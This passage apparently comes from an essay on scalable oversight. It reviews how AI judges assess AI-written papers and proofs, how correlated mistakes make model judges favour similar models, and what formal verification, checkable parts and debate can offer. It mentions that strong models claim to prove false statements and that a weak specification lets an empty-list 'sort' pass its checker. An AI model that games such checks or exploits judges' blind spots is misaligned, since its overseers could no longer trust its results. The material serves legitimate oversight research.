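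Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign of a generator-verifier gap, because AI reviewers recognised weaknesses that the agents could not repair. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The same problem arises in mathematics, where a judge that fails every proof in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) agrees with the human verdict 71.5% of the time.

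The experiment tested experts on work below their own standard, which is easier to judge than work above it. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Such bias hardly matters for papers this weak, but it could matter a lot for a strong paper with an unfamiliar method.

Ordinary peer review is less well informed and very noisy. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Even a reliable acceptance would show only that a paper had met the conference's standard, not that it was close to the best study possible on the same budget.

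### Shared mistakes

A developer who doubts one judge may ask several, but averaging their scores or taking a majority vote does not remove the mistakes they share. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the measure, κₚ, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but replaces chance agreement with the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone.

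If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both will pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κₚ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without showing the judges the right answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

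The preference extended beyond related models. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, which uses OpenAI's o3, shows a similar pattern on proofs. It made errors on 28.9% of o3's own solutions, a higher rate than for any other source.

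Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models that are no longer the strongest, and the study did not establish the cause. If the trend continues, AI judges will be most likely to share a model's mistakes when people find those mistakes hardest to see.

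Choosing judges that tend to err in opposite directions can help. The panel in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* includes one model that gives too much credit and another that gives too little. A developer can use trusted labels to detect such tendencies and then balance them.

### Formal verification

Formal verification avoids shared mistakes because a fixed set of rules replaces the judge's opinion. This matters because strong models often claim to prove false statements, as *Beyond Benchmarks* reports from a test on 87 research-level claims. A weak judge may find such a proof convincing, but Lean's checker will not accept it.

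The drawback is that somebody has to write the formal proof. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* found that models could not yet use Lean reliably on difficult research-level problems, and some systems built for the purpose cost over $50 per problem. However, models' average performance across all of MathArena's benchmarks rose from 45% to 84% in a year.

A person also has to check that the formal statement expresses what was intended. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker will confirm that it does. The requirement must also state that the output contains the same items as the input.

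A program that provably sorts every list correctly may still be very slow. A simple method that repeatedly compares neighbouring items can need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the two, needs at most about 19 million.

For sorting, we can also prove that little improvement is possible. A million items can come in 1,000,000! different orders, and each comparison has only two outcomes, so any method that works by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(1,000,000!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million. Merge sort's worst case is within 3% of this minimum. A proof of correctness would not be enough to certify merge sort as near-optimal, because a much slower program can also be proved correct. The certification depends on a lower bound that applies to every comparison method, and for most tasks nobody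 has such a bound.

### Checkable parts

When no formal language fits the work, a developer can split it into parts that a weaker judge can check. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks. Mahdavi and colleagues report that structured grading workflows brought models' grades closer to human ones. Ospanov and colleagues had each model grade every proof 16 times and used the most frequent grade. Under this method, providing both the marking scheme and a reference solution raised average agreement with the experts by 0.06, a relative gain of 24%. Some small models did worse with the extra material because they could not follow the reference solution.

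This help depends on someone having already solved the problem. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution is still an open problem. If nobody else could have done the work, the judge would have to decide for itself which parts matter.

Checking each part of a piece of work can also miss flaws in the whole. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that wrote papers and supplied code to reproduce every result. A reviewer who checked each number could have found nothing wrong, but the experts rejected the papers because the experiments did not answer the question. Similarly, every stage of a research plan can be sound even though a completely different plan would achieve far more.

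### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If a proof has 1,000 lines and a mistake in line 412, the judge may never find it alone. The opposing model can point to that line, so the judge only has to settle a dispute about one step. This works if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge can understand the objection. If both debaters make the same mistake, neither will raise it. Goel and colleagues call debate promising and leave the question of how shared errors affect it to future work.

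Ospanov and colleagues tested a related method on their 48 proofs. A model first writes a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates these defences over 16 rounds, returning more often to the grades that seem most plausible. The table shows how closely this method and an earlier one, which takes the most frequent of 16 separate grades, agree with the experts.

| Model | Most frequent grade | Defended grades |
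|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Three of the four models improved, two of them considerably. But the defences lack the rebuttals of a real debate, and one model fills every role, so its blind spots remain. The method also needs a reference solution. The results suggest that arguments help a judge use that solution, but they don't show whether debate helps it evaluate work beyond its own ability.

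Debate does have the advantage that an opponent can refute a claim of near-optimality by producing something clearly better, such as a much shorter proof or a much faster program, and even a weak judge can often compare the two. If the opponent finds nothing better, the claim remains unproven, just as KataGo's resistance to one attacker did not show that it would resist the next. The opponent is least likely to find an improvement when it shares the blind spots of the model it is criticising.
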